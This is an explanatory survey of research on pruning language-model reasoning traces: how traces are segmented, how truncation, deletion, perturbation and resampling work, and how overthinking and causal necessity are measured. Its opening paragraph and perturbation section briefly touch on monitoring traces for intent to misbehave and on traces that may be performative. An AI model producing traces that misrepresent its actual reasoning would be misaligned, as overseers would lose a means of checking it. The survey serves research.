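# Pruning reasoning traces to find which segments carry the computation

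## Reasoning traces, their segments and the ways of cutting them

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. Researchers call this working the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Pruning a trace means cutting part of it and seeing what happens to the answer. Engineers prune because every word a model writes takes computing time, and so money. Other researchers want to know which steps to reward or penalise in training, and which steps to trust when they read a trace for signs of intent to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of oversight as promising but fragile.

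An ordinary chat model will also write out steps if a user asks for them, but it tends to follow one approach and then stop. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) shows the outputs of an ordinary model and a reasoning model side by side for a simple maths problem. The ordinary model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, takes a single route to its answer and does not check it. The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, reaches an answer and then goes back over it from other angles, in passages that open with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

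*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an early version of the model, R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning. A program rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required tags, but did not score the reasoning itself. Useless sentences therefore did not lower the reward as long as the answer was correct, which is one reason to suspect that reasoning traces like R1-Zero's contain unnecessary text. The released R1 was trained further, partly on curated examples of reasoning, and Marjanović and colleagues warn that its humanlike phrasing may owe much to those examples.

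Pruning experiments need the full text of the trace. Many closed models show users only a summary of it, as Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) note in *TRACES*, so they and many other researchers use open models such as R1 and the smaller models derived from it.

### Text as working memory

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. To pick the next token, the model passes the question and everything it has written so far through a fixed stack of layers, which produces a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Every token therefore depends on all the text before it, and Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) note in *Thought Anchors* that this makes the computation hard to break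 into parts.

Because the stack of layers has a fixed height, a single run can carry out only so many operations in sequence. Korbak and colleagues explain that in transformers, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves up through the layers and across to later tokens. It can get from a high layer back to a low one only if the model writes a result out as a token, which then enters at the bottom of the stack on the next run. A long enough calculation in which each step needs the previous result therefore has to pass through the written text at some point, and in that sense the trace is working memory. *Tokenization Constraints in LLMs* (2025) gives partial sums, loop counters and flags as examples of what a written token can hold for later use.

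None of this makes any particular sentence necessary. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the written content may be wrong and that later computation may not use it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish a necessity to think out loud, on tasks that a model cannot do otherwise, from a propensity to do so on tasks that it could have done silently. The finished text can look the same in both cases, so someone has to intervene on it to tell them apart.

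### From tokens to episodes

A segment is any stretch of a trace that a researcher treats as one piece. Segments come in several sizes, all of which appear in the short invented trace in the table. In this example, a model is asked how many seats remain in a hall with 12 rows of 40 seats after the staff rope off 2 rows. Each table row contains one sentence of the trace.

| No. | Sentence | Paragraph | Thought | Episode |
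|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the number of seats that remain. | A | 1 | Reading |
| 2 | Find the open rows first, then multiply by 40. | A | 1 | Planning |
| 3 | 12 − 2 = 10 rows. | B | 1 | Calculating |
| 4 | 10 × 40 = 400 seats. | B | 1 | Calculating |
| 5 | Wait, let me check this another way. | C | 2 | Checking |
| 6 | Take the roped-off seats away from the full hall. | C | 2 | Checking |
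| 7 | The full hall has 12 × 40 = 480, and the two rows have 2 × 40 = 80. | D | 2 | Checking |
| 8 | 480 − 80 = 400, the same as before. | D | 2 | Checking |

After the trace, the model gives its answer, 400.

Tokens, such as "rows", "=" and "10", are the smallest pieces, and few of them mean much alone. Bogdan and colleagues prefer sentences, which they consider more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine several reasoning steps. In most of this literature, a step is a sentence or a short paragraph, though Belkhiter and colleagues observe that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research. They start a new step at every blank line, a rule that a program can apply while the model is still writing.

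Splitting a trace at blank lines is convenient, but Marjanović and colleagues found on inspection that R1's line breaks do not consistently match units of thought. Researchers have adjusted this rule in different ways. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the blocks between blank lines and repeatedly merges the shortest neighbouring pair until the steps reach a chosen average length. *ATTNPO* (2026) is a training method that penalises redundant steps, so it has to define where each step ends. It also looks for set phrases. "Wait" marks doubt or a change of direction, "First" marks progress, and a passage that opens with "Therefore" joins the passage before it.

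A thought is a run of steps that pursues one approach. The hall trace has two thoughts: the first counts the open rows, and the second, which opens with "Wait", subtracts the closed seats. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, collected expressions that signal a change of approach from one model's output. They then had another language model find every occurrence and judge whether the approach changed there or the phrase was only a habit of style. *When2Think* (2026) describes a trace as a sequence of thoughts, each made up of steps.

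Other papers define "thought" differently. *SmartSwitch* (2025) defines it as an independent unit aimed at one sub-problem or intermediate objective, so sentence 3, which only finds the number of open rows, could count as a thought. Marjanović and colleagues use "thought" for the entire trace. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) avoids the word and cuts only where the problem-solving strategy changes, so a "Wait" that introduces no new strategy does not mark a boundary. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a related unit, the solution, as a part of the output that explicitly contains an answer. The two thoughts in the hall trace are also solutions because each arrives at 400, but an approach that the model drops halfway is only a thought.

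An episode is a run of steps that serves one function, such as planning, calculating or checking. Alan Schoenfeld developed the idea from hundreds of hours of recordings of students talking aloud while they worked on unfamiliar maths problems. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to R1 with seven labels: Read, Analyze, Plan, Implement, Explore, Verify and Monitor. Monitor covers moments of hesitation such as "But wait, hold on." *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) later added an eighth label, Answer, and labels each sentence using the surrounding text as context.

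Episodes are awkward to label because one can contain others. Sentences 5 to 8 are all part of a check, but on its own sentence 6 is a plan and sentence 7 is a calculation. Li and colleagues dealt with this by annotating at two levels, with three broad labels for paragraphs and the seven finer ones for sentences. An episode can also be smaller than a thought. Thoughts are divided by approach and episodes by function, so the first thought in the hall trace contains three episodes.

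### Five ways to interfere with a trace

People say that part of a trace "can be cut" based on procedures that differ in what the researcher holds fixed and what the model is then allowed to write.

| Operation | What stays fixed | What the model writes anew |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation with forced answering | The question and the trace up to the cut | The answer only |
| Deletion | The question and the whole trace except the removed segment | Usually the answer only |
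| Perturbation | The question and the text around the altered segment, or only the text before it | The answer, or everything after the altered segment |
| Resampling | The question and the trace up to the cut | The rest of the trace and the answer |
| Fine-tuning on pruned traces | The question, but none of the old trace | A whole new trace and answer, with altered weights |

Truncation keeps the trace from its start to a chosen point, called the prefix, and discards the rest. The model would normally continue reasoning from there, so the researcher appends a phrase that forces an immediate answer. Bogdan and colleagues use "Therefore, the final answer is", followed by the opening of an answer box. If the hall trace is cut after sentence 3, the model must get from "10 rows" to a number of seats without writing any steps in between. Guan and colleagues cut a single trace at each step boundary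 in turn and sample several answers at each cut, so that only the amount of retained text varies. Early exit is truncation during generation. A stopping rule ends the reasoning while the model is still writing, so the rest of the trace is never generated and the rule can't take it into account.

Deletion removes a segment from the middle of a trace and keeps the text on both sides. If we delete sentence 3 from the hall trace, the model can no longer read "12 − 2 = 10", but sentence 4 still opens with a 10, which the model wrote when sentence 3 was in place. A gentler variant keeps the segment in the text but blocks the model's access to it. Bogdan and colleagues do this by switching off attention from all later text to one chosen sentence. Attention is the mechanism by which a token draws on earlier tokens. They then measure how far the model's probabilities for the existing later tokens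 shift, without having the model write anything new.

A perturbation keeps the segment but changes its content. For example, a researcher might change "10 rows" to "11 rows" in sentence 3. If sentences 4 to 8 stay as they were, the trace still contains 400 twice, and the model may well answer 400. If the researcher discards those sentences and lets the model continue from the altered line, it may compute 11 × 40 = 440, or it may correct the error. Both count as perturbation, but they are very different tests. Korbak and colleagues list such experiments among the ways to measure whether a trace causally affects the answer. In their view, an answer that seldom changes could indicate that the trace is performative.

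Resampling also starts from a prefix, but it adds no forcing phrase, and the model can be run to the end of its reasoning any number of times. Bogdan and colleagues generate 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, then compare the two sets of answers. When the sentence is removed, the model may write it again in other words, so the comparison would be between the sentence and its own paraphrase. They therefore score how similar in meaning the original sentence and its replacement are, and count only the continuations in which the model wrote a sentence with a different meaning.

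Fine-tuning on pruned traces differs more from the other operations than they do from one another. The researcher shortens many traces, trains the model further on the short versions and then tests it on new questions. Chen and colleagues prepare their training text by removing redundant solutions from a model's own responses. For the hall question, the shortened example might end at sentence 4. Any change in accuracy is then measured in a model with different weights, which may have learned to do without the missing text.

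### Comparing the answers

Accuracy is the share of questions, or of repeated attempts at one question, that the model answers correctly. Answer confidence is the probability the model assigns to a particular answer when a forcing phrase makes it answer immediately. KL divergence measures how much two distributions of answers differ. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and it rises even if the model only switches from one wrong answer to another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

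A segment is removable under a stated kind of cut if accuracy stays about the same without it. Deleting sentence 3 of the hall trace could leave accuracy about the same, because sentence 4 contains the 10, but the answers could still shift if the model had to continue from an altered version of sentence 3.

Confidence can also be used to locate a turning point called the commitment boundary, the step at which confidence in an answer, under forced answering, jumps the most. *Oops, Wait* (2026) uses a jump of this kind to classify each "wait" as rethinking if it comes before the jump and re-checking if it comes after. If confidence in 400 jumps the most at sentence 4, the "Wait" in sentence 5 is a re-check, even if it sounds like doubt.

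Overthinking is reasoning that continues after it has stopped improving the answer. Chen and colleagues criticized models in the style of OpenAI's o1 for it in December 2024. Papers differ on where the improvement stops. Chen and colleagues use the first correct answer in the text, which comes at sentence 4 in the hall trace. Guan and colleagues use the shortest prefix that reaches the highest accuracy measured anywhere along the trace, which could end at sentence 3 if the model can multiply 10 by 40 without writing it down. Taken literally, their rule counts an entire trace as overthinking when no prefix yields a correct answer. *Concise-9B* (2026) uses the term "slack" for the thinking after the forced answer has settled on the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct, so measuring slack doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

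## What surviving accuracy can and cannot prove

Suppose a researcher removes a segment from many traces, and the model still answers as many questions correctly as before. It is tempting to draw a chain of conclusions from this:

1. Accuracy survives the removal of the segment.
2. So the answer did not depend on the segment.
3. So the segment did no computation.
4. So the researcher cut between real units of the reasoning.

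The top line is a measurement. Each line below it needs an extra assumption, and those assumptions fail on quite ordinary traces.

### The bases problem

*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete trace for a question from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. The question asks for the sum of all integer bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The answer is 70.

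The table splits this trace into seven segments. Its last two columns contain reasoned predictions about the effects of different cuts, not experimental results. The final column assumes that the model accepts the altered text and continues from it.

| Segment | What the trace contains | Work left if the trace stops here | Expected answer if the model continues from an altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
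| Setup | 17 means b + 7, and 97 means 9b + 7 | Remainder, divisors, bases, sum | 73, with 9b + 5 in place of 9b + 7 |
| Remainder | 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, so b + 7 divides 56 | Divisors, bases, sum | 78, with 54 in place of 56 |
| Divisors | Only 28 and 56 are larger than 16 | Bases, sum | 49, with 28 left out |
| Bases | b = 21 or b = 49 | Sum | 71, with 22 in place of 21 |
| Sum | 21 + 49 = 70 | None | 80, with 80 in place of 70 |
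| Checks | 196 ÷ 28 = 7 and 448 ÷ 56 = 8 | None | Probably 70 after a second look, with a division that fails |
| Restated answer | "Thus answer 70" and similar lines | None | 70 or 71, with 71 in place of 70 |

In the printed trace, the checks and the restated answers alternate, but it is simpler to treat them as two segments.

Truncation with forced answering should get easier as the cut moves down the table. If the trace is cut after the setup, the model has to find the remainder, the divisors, the bases and the sum without writing anything, but if it is cut after the bases, the model only has to add 21 and 49.

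Deletion should give very different results. The number 70 appears seven times in the trace, once in the sum and six times afterwards, so deleting any one of the seven segments leaves at least one copy of the answer for the model to read. Every segment should therefore look removable, even the remainder, where the model got the 56 that it later factorised.

If the researcher changes a segment, discards everything after it and lets the model continue, most of the segments should matter again. With the remainder changed to 54, for example, the divisors above 16 are 18, 27 and 54, which give bases 11, 20 and 47 and a sum of 78. The model might catch this error when it checks base 11, where the two numerals equal 18 and 106, because 18 does not divide 106. A wrong sum would be harder to catch, because the checks test each base separately and never repeat the addition.

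Resampling from just before the remainder probably wouldn't change much, because the model would likely derive the 56 again in other words. Fine-tuning on traces without checks might not change the answer to this question either. Any harm would be more likely to appear on questions where the model's first attempt is wrong.

### Where the inferences fail

Accuracy is an average, so it stays the same if, out of 100 answers, a cut makes 8 correct ones wrong and 8 wrong ones correct. The model may also redo the work that was cut. When Chen, Liao and colleagues removed the whole trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of the AIME problems if it could write freely before answering, and none if it had to answer at once. When the model can write freely, a good score after a cut may therefore show only that it can solve the problem again.

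Surviving accuracy shows that the answer did not depend on a deleted segment only if nothing else in the trace can replace that segment. In the bases trace, the sum and the restated answers can replace each other, so deleting either one alone has no effect. This doesn't show that the model needs neither. Even with both deleted, the trace still contains 21 and 49, which most models could add without writing out the sum.

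Even if the answer did not depend on a segment, the model may still have done some computation there. To check base 21, for example, the model works out that 9 × 21 + 7 is 196 and divides by 28. This is real arithmetic, even though it leaves the answer at 70. The remainder is a different sort of counterexample, because the model used that result and carried it into later text. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) count a step as redundant if the model no longer needs it to reach the correct answer, and they state that whether the model generated the step in vain is a separate question.

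A harmless cut is evidence of a real boundary only if a cut in the wrong place would have done damage. If a long passage has no effect on the answer, a researcher can start and stop the cut anywhere inside it, even halfway through a word, without reducing accuracy. Chen, Liao and colleagues replaced every letter in a set of traces with a mask symbol, and accuracy rose from 91.3% to 96.0%. That cut altered almost every line of the text, and "the letters" are not a plausible unit of computation. To show that a boundary is real, a researcher has to show that cuts there affect accuracy differently from cuts of the same size elsewhere.

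### Four kinds of dependence

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "depend" for four different relations.

An answer can depend on the finished text, in the sense that the model would answer differently if part of the existing trace were missing. Deletion and truncation with forced answering both test this, but the result also reflects how much the model can do without the text. Zhai and colleagues describe two DeepSeek-R1 traces in which the opening step was enough for a correct answer. In an 86-step trace about the domain of a logarithm, that step already contains the solution. In a 141-step trace about seating people in a circle, it only sets up the count, so whichever model gives the answer has to do the counting. Yet by Zhai and colleagues' measure, 98.8% of the first trace and 99.3% of the second are redundant.

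Later text can depend on earlier text. The model wrote "divisors of 56" because it had just written that b + 7 divides 56. Deleting the earlier segment cannot detect this dependence if the later text stays in place, because the dependent text is already written. The researcher has to discard the later text and let the model write it again, or block attention to the segment and see whether the later tokens become less probable.

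Training on a segment can improve a model even when removing that segment would not change the trace's answer. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang, Deng and colleagues found this effect for the text after a trace's first candidate answer. They took correct traces in which the right answer came up more than six times, cut them at each of the first six candidate answers, and fine-tuned two models on each version. Every training set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer traces covered fewer questions. On average, the models trained on traces cut at the sixth answer scored 4.05 percentage points higher than those trained on traces cut at the first. More accurate first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3 points.

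Finally, an answer can depend on hidden computation that the model does while writing a segment. Later tokens can draw on the model's internal results for earlier ones, even if those results never appear in words. While the model writes out what 17 means in base b, its layers might already be doing part of the computation that leads to 56. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which transformers did well on demanding tasks with meaningless filler tokens in place of intermediate steps. The filler tokens gave the model more positions at which to compute.

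Ordinary deletion cannot isolate this last kind of dependence because it removes the words and the positions together, and the model then computes new internal results for the remaining text. If accuracy survives, the hidden computation may have been useless, or the model may have repeated it at another position. Replacing a segment with filler of the same length is a better test because it removes the words but keeps the number of positions fixed.

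### Two segments that do the same job

Philosophers of causation have long discussed the problem of stand-ins. *Causes and Explanations* uses the example of two arsonists who each drop a lit match in a dry forest. In one version, either match is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other, both are needed. *Actual Causation in CP-logic* (2011) points out that the obvious test, whether the forest would have burned without a given match, fails in the first version. The forest would still burn if one arsonist were stopped, so by this test neither arsonist caused the fire.

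The matches correspond to two segments, A and B, and the fire corresponds to a correct answer. We assume that the model always answers correctly with both segments and never with neither.

| Measure | Either segment is enough | The answer needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost by deleting A only | 0 | 1 |
| Accuracy lost by deleting both | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy with A only | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
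| Degree of responsibility of A | 1/2 | 1 |

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a payoff among players. Applied to a trace, a segment's Shapley value is the accuracy gained when that segment is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the segments. In a trace with two segments, A and B, if either is enough for the correct answer, A adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If the answer needs both, A adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. A's Shapley value is one half in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

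*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) recommends the Shapley value over single deletion for this reason. When two parts of a model play the same critical role and only one of them is needed, single deletion scores both at zero, while the Shapley value gives them equal credit. This corrects the worst error of single deletion, but as the table shows, the researcher cannot tell from a Shapley value of one half whether it is safe to delete A.

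Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that does separate the two situations. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) illustrates this with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, five votes have to change before any remaining vote for the winner is decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is decisive and the degree is 1.

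Suppose that any one of the seven copies of 70 in the bases trace is enough. Single deletion then gives every copy a score of 0. The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility are both 1/7 for each copy.

Zhai and colleagues report that traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B come close to the case where either of two segments is enough. In more than half of its correct traces, the model could answer correctly from the opening step alone. In a separate test on 120 correct traces from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a judge recovered the answer every time from the last 5% of the trace. With both segments available, single deletions should rarely change the answer, and only 3 of 2,604 did. However, the search for the shortest sufficient prefix starts at one step, so the opening-step figure also counts any questions QwQ could answer with no trace.

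*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that if a model had several routes to the answer, its reasoning would look unnecessary to the answer even if it used every route. The paper tries to rule this out for GPT-5.4 on classifying text as positive or negative. Only 0.1% of the steps counted as necessary on that task, which the paper takes to imply at least 1,000 independent routes, an absurd number. The same calculation gives about three routes for a model with 37% of its steps counted as necessary, and one route for DeepSeek-R1 on school maths, where the figure was 91%.

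These figures fit the rule that the number of routes equals 1 divided by the necessity score. That rule would make sense for the degree of responsibility, but not for single deletion, where two fully sufficient routes already bring the score to zero. The low score does not establish the conclusion about GPT-5.4, though that conclusion may well be right, since a strong model can probably judge a text's tone without writing any steps.

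Testing every combination of segments would settle most of these questions, but the number of combinations doubles with each added segment. The bases trace has 128 combinations. Zhai and colleagues' correct QwQ traces on MATH-500 average 46 steps, and a trace of that length has about 70 trillion. *SalaMAnder* (2025) makes the calculation manageable by treating whole mathematical expressions as the units and sampling combinations of them. A precaution that takes less computation is to report accuracy both after deleting a segment and after keeping only that segment. In the two-segment table, those two numbers are enough to distinguish the cases.

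### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

*Probabilities of Causation* (2013) sets out the terms statisticians use for these questions, which apply to any cause and effect. The probability of necessity is the chance that the effect would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. Courts ask for something like this when deciding whether an exposure caused a particular person's disease. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that introducing the cause would have produced the effect, given that neither occurred. The probability of necessity and sufficiency, or PNS, is the chance that the effect would occur with the cause and would not occur without it.

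Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, adapted these ideas to traces. They call a whole trace sufficient if imposing it would turn a wrong answer into the correct one, and in practice they score it 1 if it leads to the correct answer and 0 if it does not. They test each step for necessity by replacing it with a different one, letting a model write everything that follows, and checking whether the answer is now wrong.

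Write S for the original trace, S′ for the trace with the replaced step and its new continuation, and y for the correct answer. Their definition is

PNS = P(the answer from S is y, and the answer from S′ is not y).

If the original trace always leads to the correct answer, the first condition always holds and the formula reduces to

PNS = 1 − P(the answer from S′ is y).

If a researcher replaces a step, generates ten continuations and eight still reach the correct answer, the step's PNS is 0.2. Yu and colleagues drop steps whose PNS is below a chosen threshold and repeat the process until every remaining step meets it.

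When the original trace sometimes fails, they subtract one success rate from the other instead. This assumes monotonicity, meaning that corrupting a step never fixes an answer that would otherwise have been wrong. The assumption fails if the corruption cancels out another mistake.

This test measures something different from deletion. In one version of the procedure, the instructions require the model's replacement to differ in meaning from the original step. In the bases problem, the model could skip the divisors of 56, try bases one by one from 10 upwards, find 21 and 49, and still answer 70. The divisors step would then get a low PNS, although both bases in the original trace came from it. A low score here means that the model can reach the answer another way, which is useful for shortening traces but is little evidence of how the model reached the answer the first time.

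The procedure can shorten traces a great deal. For R1's traces on MATH-500, with another DeepSeek model writing the replacements, the average length fell from 829 words to 215 and accuracy rose from 93.2% to 97.6%. On AIME problems, the average length fell from 3,053 words to 1,639 and accuracy rose from 79.2% to 92.6%. Traces from Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, were already short and left less to remove, going from 531 words on AIME to between 512 and 523.

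The gains in accuracy are hard to interpret because the procedure takes the correct answer as an input. They were measured on edited traces for questions whose answers the researchers already had, not on a model's attempts at new questions. Yu and colleagues also found that the average PNS of the steps rose after pruning, but removing low-scoring steps tends to raise the average anyway. Another departure from the formula is that a separate model scores each new continuation for coherence as well as for the correct answer, so a clumsy continuation that reaches the right answer can make the original step look more necessary than it was.

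A fairer test is to put pruned traces in the prompt as examples and ask new questions. With these prompts, DeepSeek-V3 scored 96.2% on MATH-500 and wrote 137 words on average, compared with 93.2% and 599 words with ordinary examples. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's score on the same problems fell from 84.0% to 81.2%. The prompts with pruned examples also told the model to leave out unnecessary steps, so the shorter answers cannot be attributed to the examples alone.

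### What a passing check is worth

Single-trace tests are most misleading for segments that check earlier work. A check that passes doesn't change the answer, so deleting it from that trace does no harm. But the outcome is still open when the model begins the check, and the check is useful because of what the model would do after a failure.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right at first, and then checks every answer. It finds and corrects 3 of its 10 errors without changing any correct answers, which raises its accuracy from 90% to 93%. The check changed nothing in the other 97 traces, so a researcher who deleted checks from those traces one by one would find no effect. Yet removing the checks from all 100 traces would leave 3 more answers wrong. Passing the check also makes an answer slightly more likely to be right. Of the 97 answers that passed, 90 (about 93%) are correct,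 compared with 90% of all answers before the check.

The proportions in real traces look fairly similar. Kang and colleagues studied eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 traces from each model. They used another language model to find every candidate answer in a trace, and called the text between one candidate and the next a reflection. More than 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Even so, the final answers were 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

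The text after the first candidate answer took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of all tokens, so a user who pays by the token might reasonably give up a point or two of accuracy to avoid it. Oddly, the models rechecked their answers more often on the easier problem sets, where there were fewer mistakes to find.

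## Stopping early: when the text so far is enough

If a model keeps writing long after it has reached the right answer, the obvious remedy is to stop it sooner. In their 2024 paper on overthinking, Chen and colleagues described how QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, answered the question "what is 2 plus 3?" It used 901 tokens and wrote 13 solutions, all arriving at 5, although the first took only 39 tokens. In later solutions it counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction and converted the numbers into binary and Roman numerals.

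### Counting where the answers appear

Chen and colleagues measured how common this was by collecting responses to three sets of maths problems, ranging from elementary-school arithmetic to the competition problems of MATH-500, and having another language model split each response into solutions. They studied QwQ and, in a 2025 revision of the paper, DeepSeek-R1. The models averaged 3.1 to 4.5 solutions per response, with the highest average on the easiest set. More than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer had it in the first solution.

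They summarised the waste with a measure called outcome efficiency:

outcome efficiency = the average of σ × (tokens up to the first correct answer ÷ all tokens in the response)

Here σ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct and 0 otherwise. The response about 2 plus 3 scores 39 ÷ 901, or 4.3%. Across the three problem sets, QwQ scored between 41.9% and 52.3%, and R1 between 45.9% and 51.0%.

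These scores reflect both accuracy and wasted tokens, since a response with no correct answer scores zero, so they can't be read as the share of useful tokens. On MATH-500, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model that writes one solution and stops, scored 75.4%, which is its accuracy. QwQ scored 52.3% with an accuracy of 93.0%. Dividing QwQ's score by its accuracy suggests that about 56% of the tokens in its successful responses came before or at the first correct answer.

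A later solution might still be worth having if it tried a new method. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second measure, process efficiency, which ignores correctness:

process efficiency = the average of (tokens in solutions that use a new strategy ÷ all tokens in the response)

GPT-4o grouped the solutions in each response by strategy. The 13 solutions to 2 plus 3 fell into seven groups, and solutions with a new approach made up 35.8% of the text. On the three problem sets, that share was between 62.0% and 71.2% for the two models. The second solution often repeated the first one's method as a double check, and the third was more likely to use a different one.

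Both measures are based on finished text. Nobody stopped the model at its first correct answer to see what it would have said. It might have been able to answer before it wrote the number down, or it might not have been ready to answer even when the number first appeared.

Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) address that last possibility in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*. A program scans a trace sentence by sentence until it can extract an answer that matches the known correct one. Because the right number can turn up inside an unfinished calculation or a provisional remark, they then test whether the model can safely stop there. Starting from that sentence, they add "Final Answer" to each successive prefix and let the model complete it. They accept the first prefix from which the model gives the same answer and ends its thinking, and then have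 it write its final response from scratch.

During training, this procedure produced an acceptable shortened version of 87.20% of the sampled traces. The other 12.80%, which would include any traces with no correct answer, stayed unchanged. Of the shortened versions, 99.40% still led to a correct final response. On these maths problems, the text up to around the first correct answer is therefore usually enough, though the procedure needs an answer key to find that point.

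### Cutting the trace at every step

Guan and colleagues measured how well the model could answer from each prefix, rather than looking for answers in the text. They tested gpt-oss-20b, two Qwen3 reasoning models and three smaller models derived from R1. The 963 questions came from MATH-500, three years of AIME, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, and the programming tasks of LiveCodeBench. Each model wrote 16 traces per question. The average trace had 8,281 tokens, or about 32 steps averaging 256 tokens each. At every cut, including one before the first step and one after the last, the model wrote 16 separate answers.

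Write P(k) for the share of those 16 answers that are correct when the model has only the first k steps, and L(k) for the number of tokens in those steps. The whole trace has n steps. The reference point k* is the earliest cut at which P(k) reaches its highest value. The two measures are then

overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*) ÷ L(n)

accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

If accuracy peaks at 90% after 3,000 tokens of a 10,000-token trace and ends at 80%, the overthinking ratio is 70% and the accuracy degradation is 10 percentage points. The table gives the averages over the six models and their accuracy with no trace.

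| Questions | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation (points) | Accuracy with no trace | Accuracy of original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 57.2% | 4.88 | 13.07% | 67.16% |
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.83 | 69.11% | 94.64% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 61.4% | 16.98 | 37.04% | 63.19% |
| LiveCodeBench | 59.9% | 12.42 | 25.79% | 62.14% |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.03 | 36.25% | 71.78% |

On average, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the best measured point, and the full trace was 9.03 points less accurate than that point. Thinking still roughly doubled accuracy overall, as the last two columns show. Accuracy degradation compares the full trace with the same trace's best cut, chosen after the fact. Because the full trace is one of the cuts, the result can't be negative, even if longer thinking always helps.

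The procedure also allowed the model to keep reasoning in its answer. The model could write up to 4,096 tokens after each cut, and for maths and science questions the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A prefix could therefore pass the test while part of the working was still missing. The option to reason in the answer probably helps explain how the models solved 69.11% of MATH-500 with no trace. It also means that the reference point can come before the end of the computation, and the overthinking ratio doesn't count the tokens written after the cut.

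The ratio also counts traces that never yield a correct answer as 100% overthinking. On AIME, the smallest R1-derived model got more than half of its original answers wrong, so some of what the ratio counts as surplus reasoning may be failed reasoning on questions that were too hard.

### How much of the gap is chance

The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Suppose a model's true chance of answering correctly is 50% at each of 20 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the measured accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 16), or 12.5 points. The highest of the 20 measurements is, on average, almost 23 points above the true value. The measurement at the end of the trace averages 50%, so the expected accuracy degradation is about 23 points even though the model's true accuracy stayed the same throughout.

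Real traces are usually less noisy, because accuracy varies less by chance when it is near 0% or 100%. In their appendix, Guan and colleagues repeated the calculation with random subsets of the 16 answers, which lets us estimate the real effect.

| Answers per cut | Accuracy degradation (points) | Overthinking ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.07 | 74.69% |
| 8 | 9.87 | 69.09% |
| 12 | 9.34 | 66.22% |
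| 16 | 9.03 | 64.34% |

Both measures fall as the number of answers rises, as expected if chance inflates them. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, m, and the formula 7.0 + 8.2 ÷ √m matches all four figures for accuracy degradation to within 0.05 points. With unlimited answers, the degradation would be about 7 points. So chance probably accounts for about 2 of the 9 points, far less than in the flat example but still over a fifth of the total.

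The paper's 95% interval for the 9.03 figure, from 8.36 to 9.72, doesn't rule out 7. Guan and colleagues computed it by resampling questions and traces while keeping each set of 16 answers fixed, so it leaves out the error from using only 16 answers. The overthinking ratio is harder to correct because it doesn't fit the square-root formula as well. It was still falling, by almost 2 points between 12 and 16 answers, so the true share could be well below 64.3%.

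Hindsight explains some of the remaining degradation. If a model can't work out the answer to a GPQA question and a researcher stops it early, it guesses among four options and is right 25% of the time. If it continues reasoning and settles on a wrong option, its accuracy drops to zero. The measure counts this as a degradation of 25 points, although the model lost only the chance of a lucky guess. GPQA has the highest accuracy degradation of the four groups, and guessing may be part of the reason.

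Guan and colleagues also worked out how much accuracy a perfect stopping rule could gain under different restrictions. Answering from the full traces gave 72.33%. A rule that picked the best stopping point for each trace would reach about 81%. The maximum would drop to about 76% if all 16 traces for a question had to stop at the same number of tokens, and to about 73% if the rule could only choose between full thinking and none.

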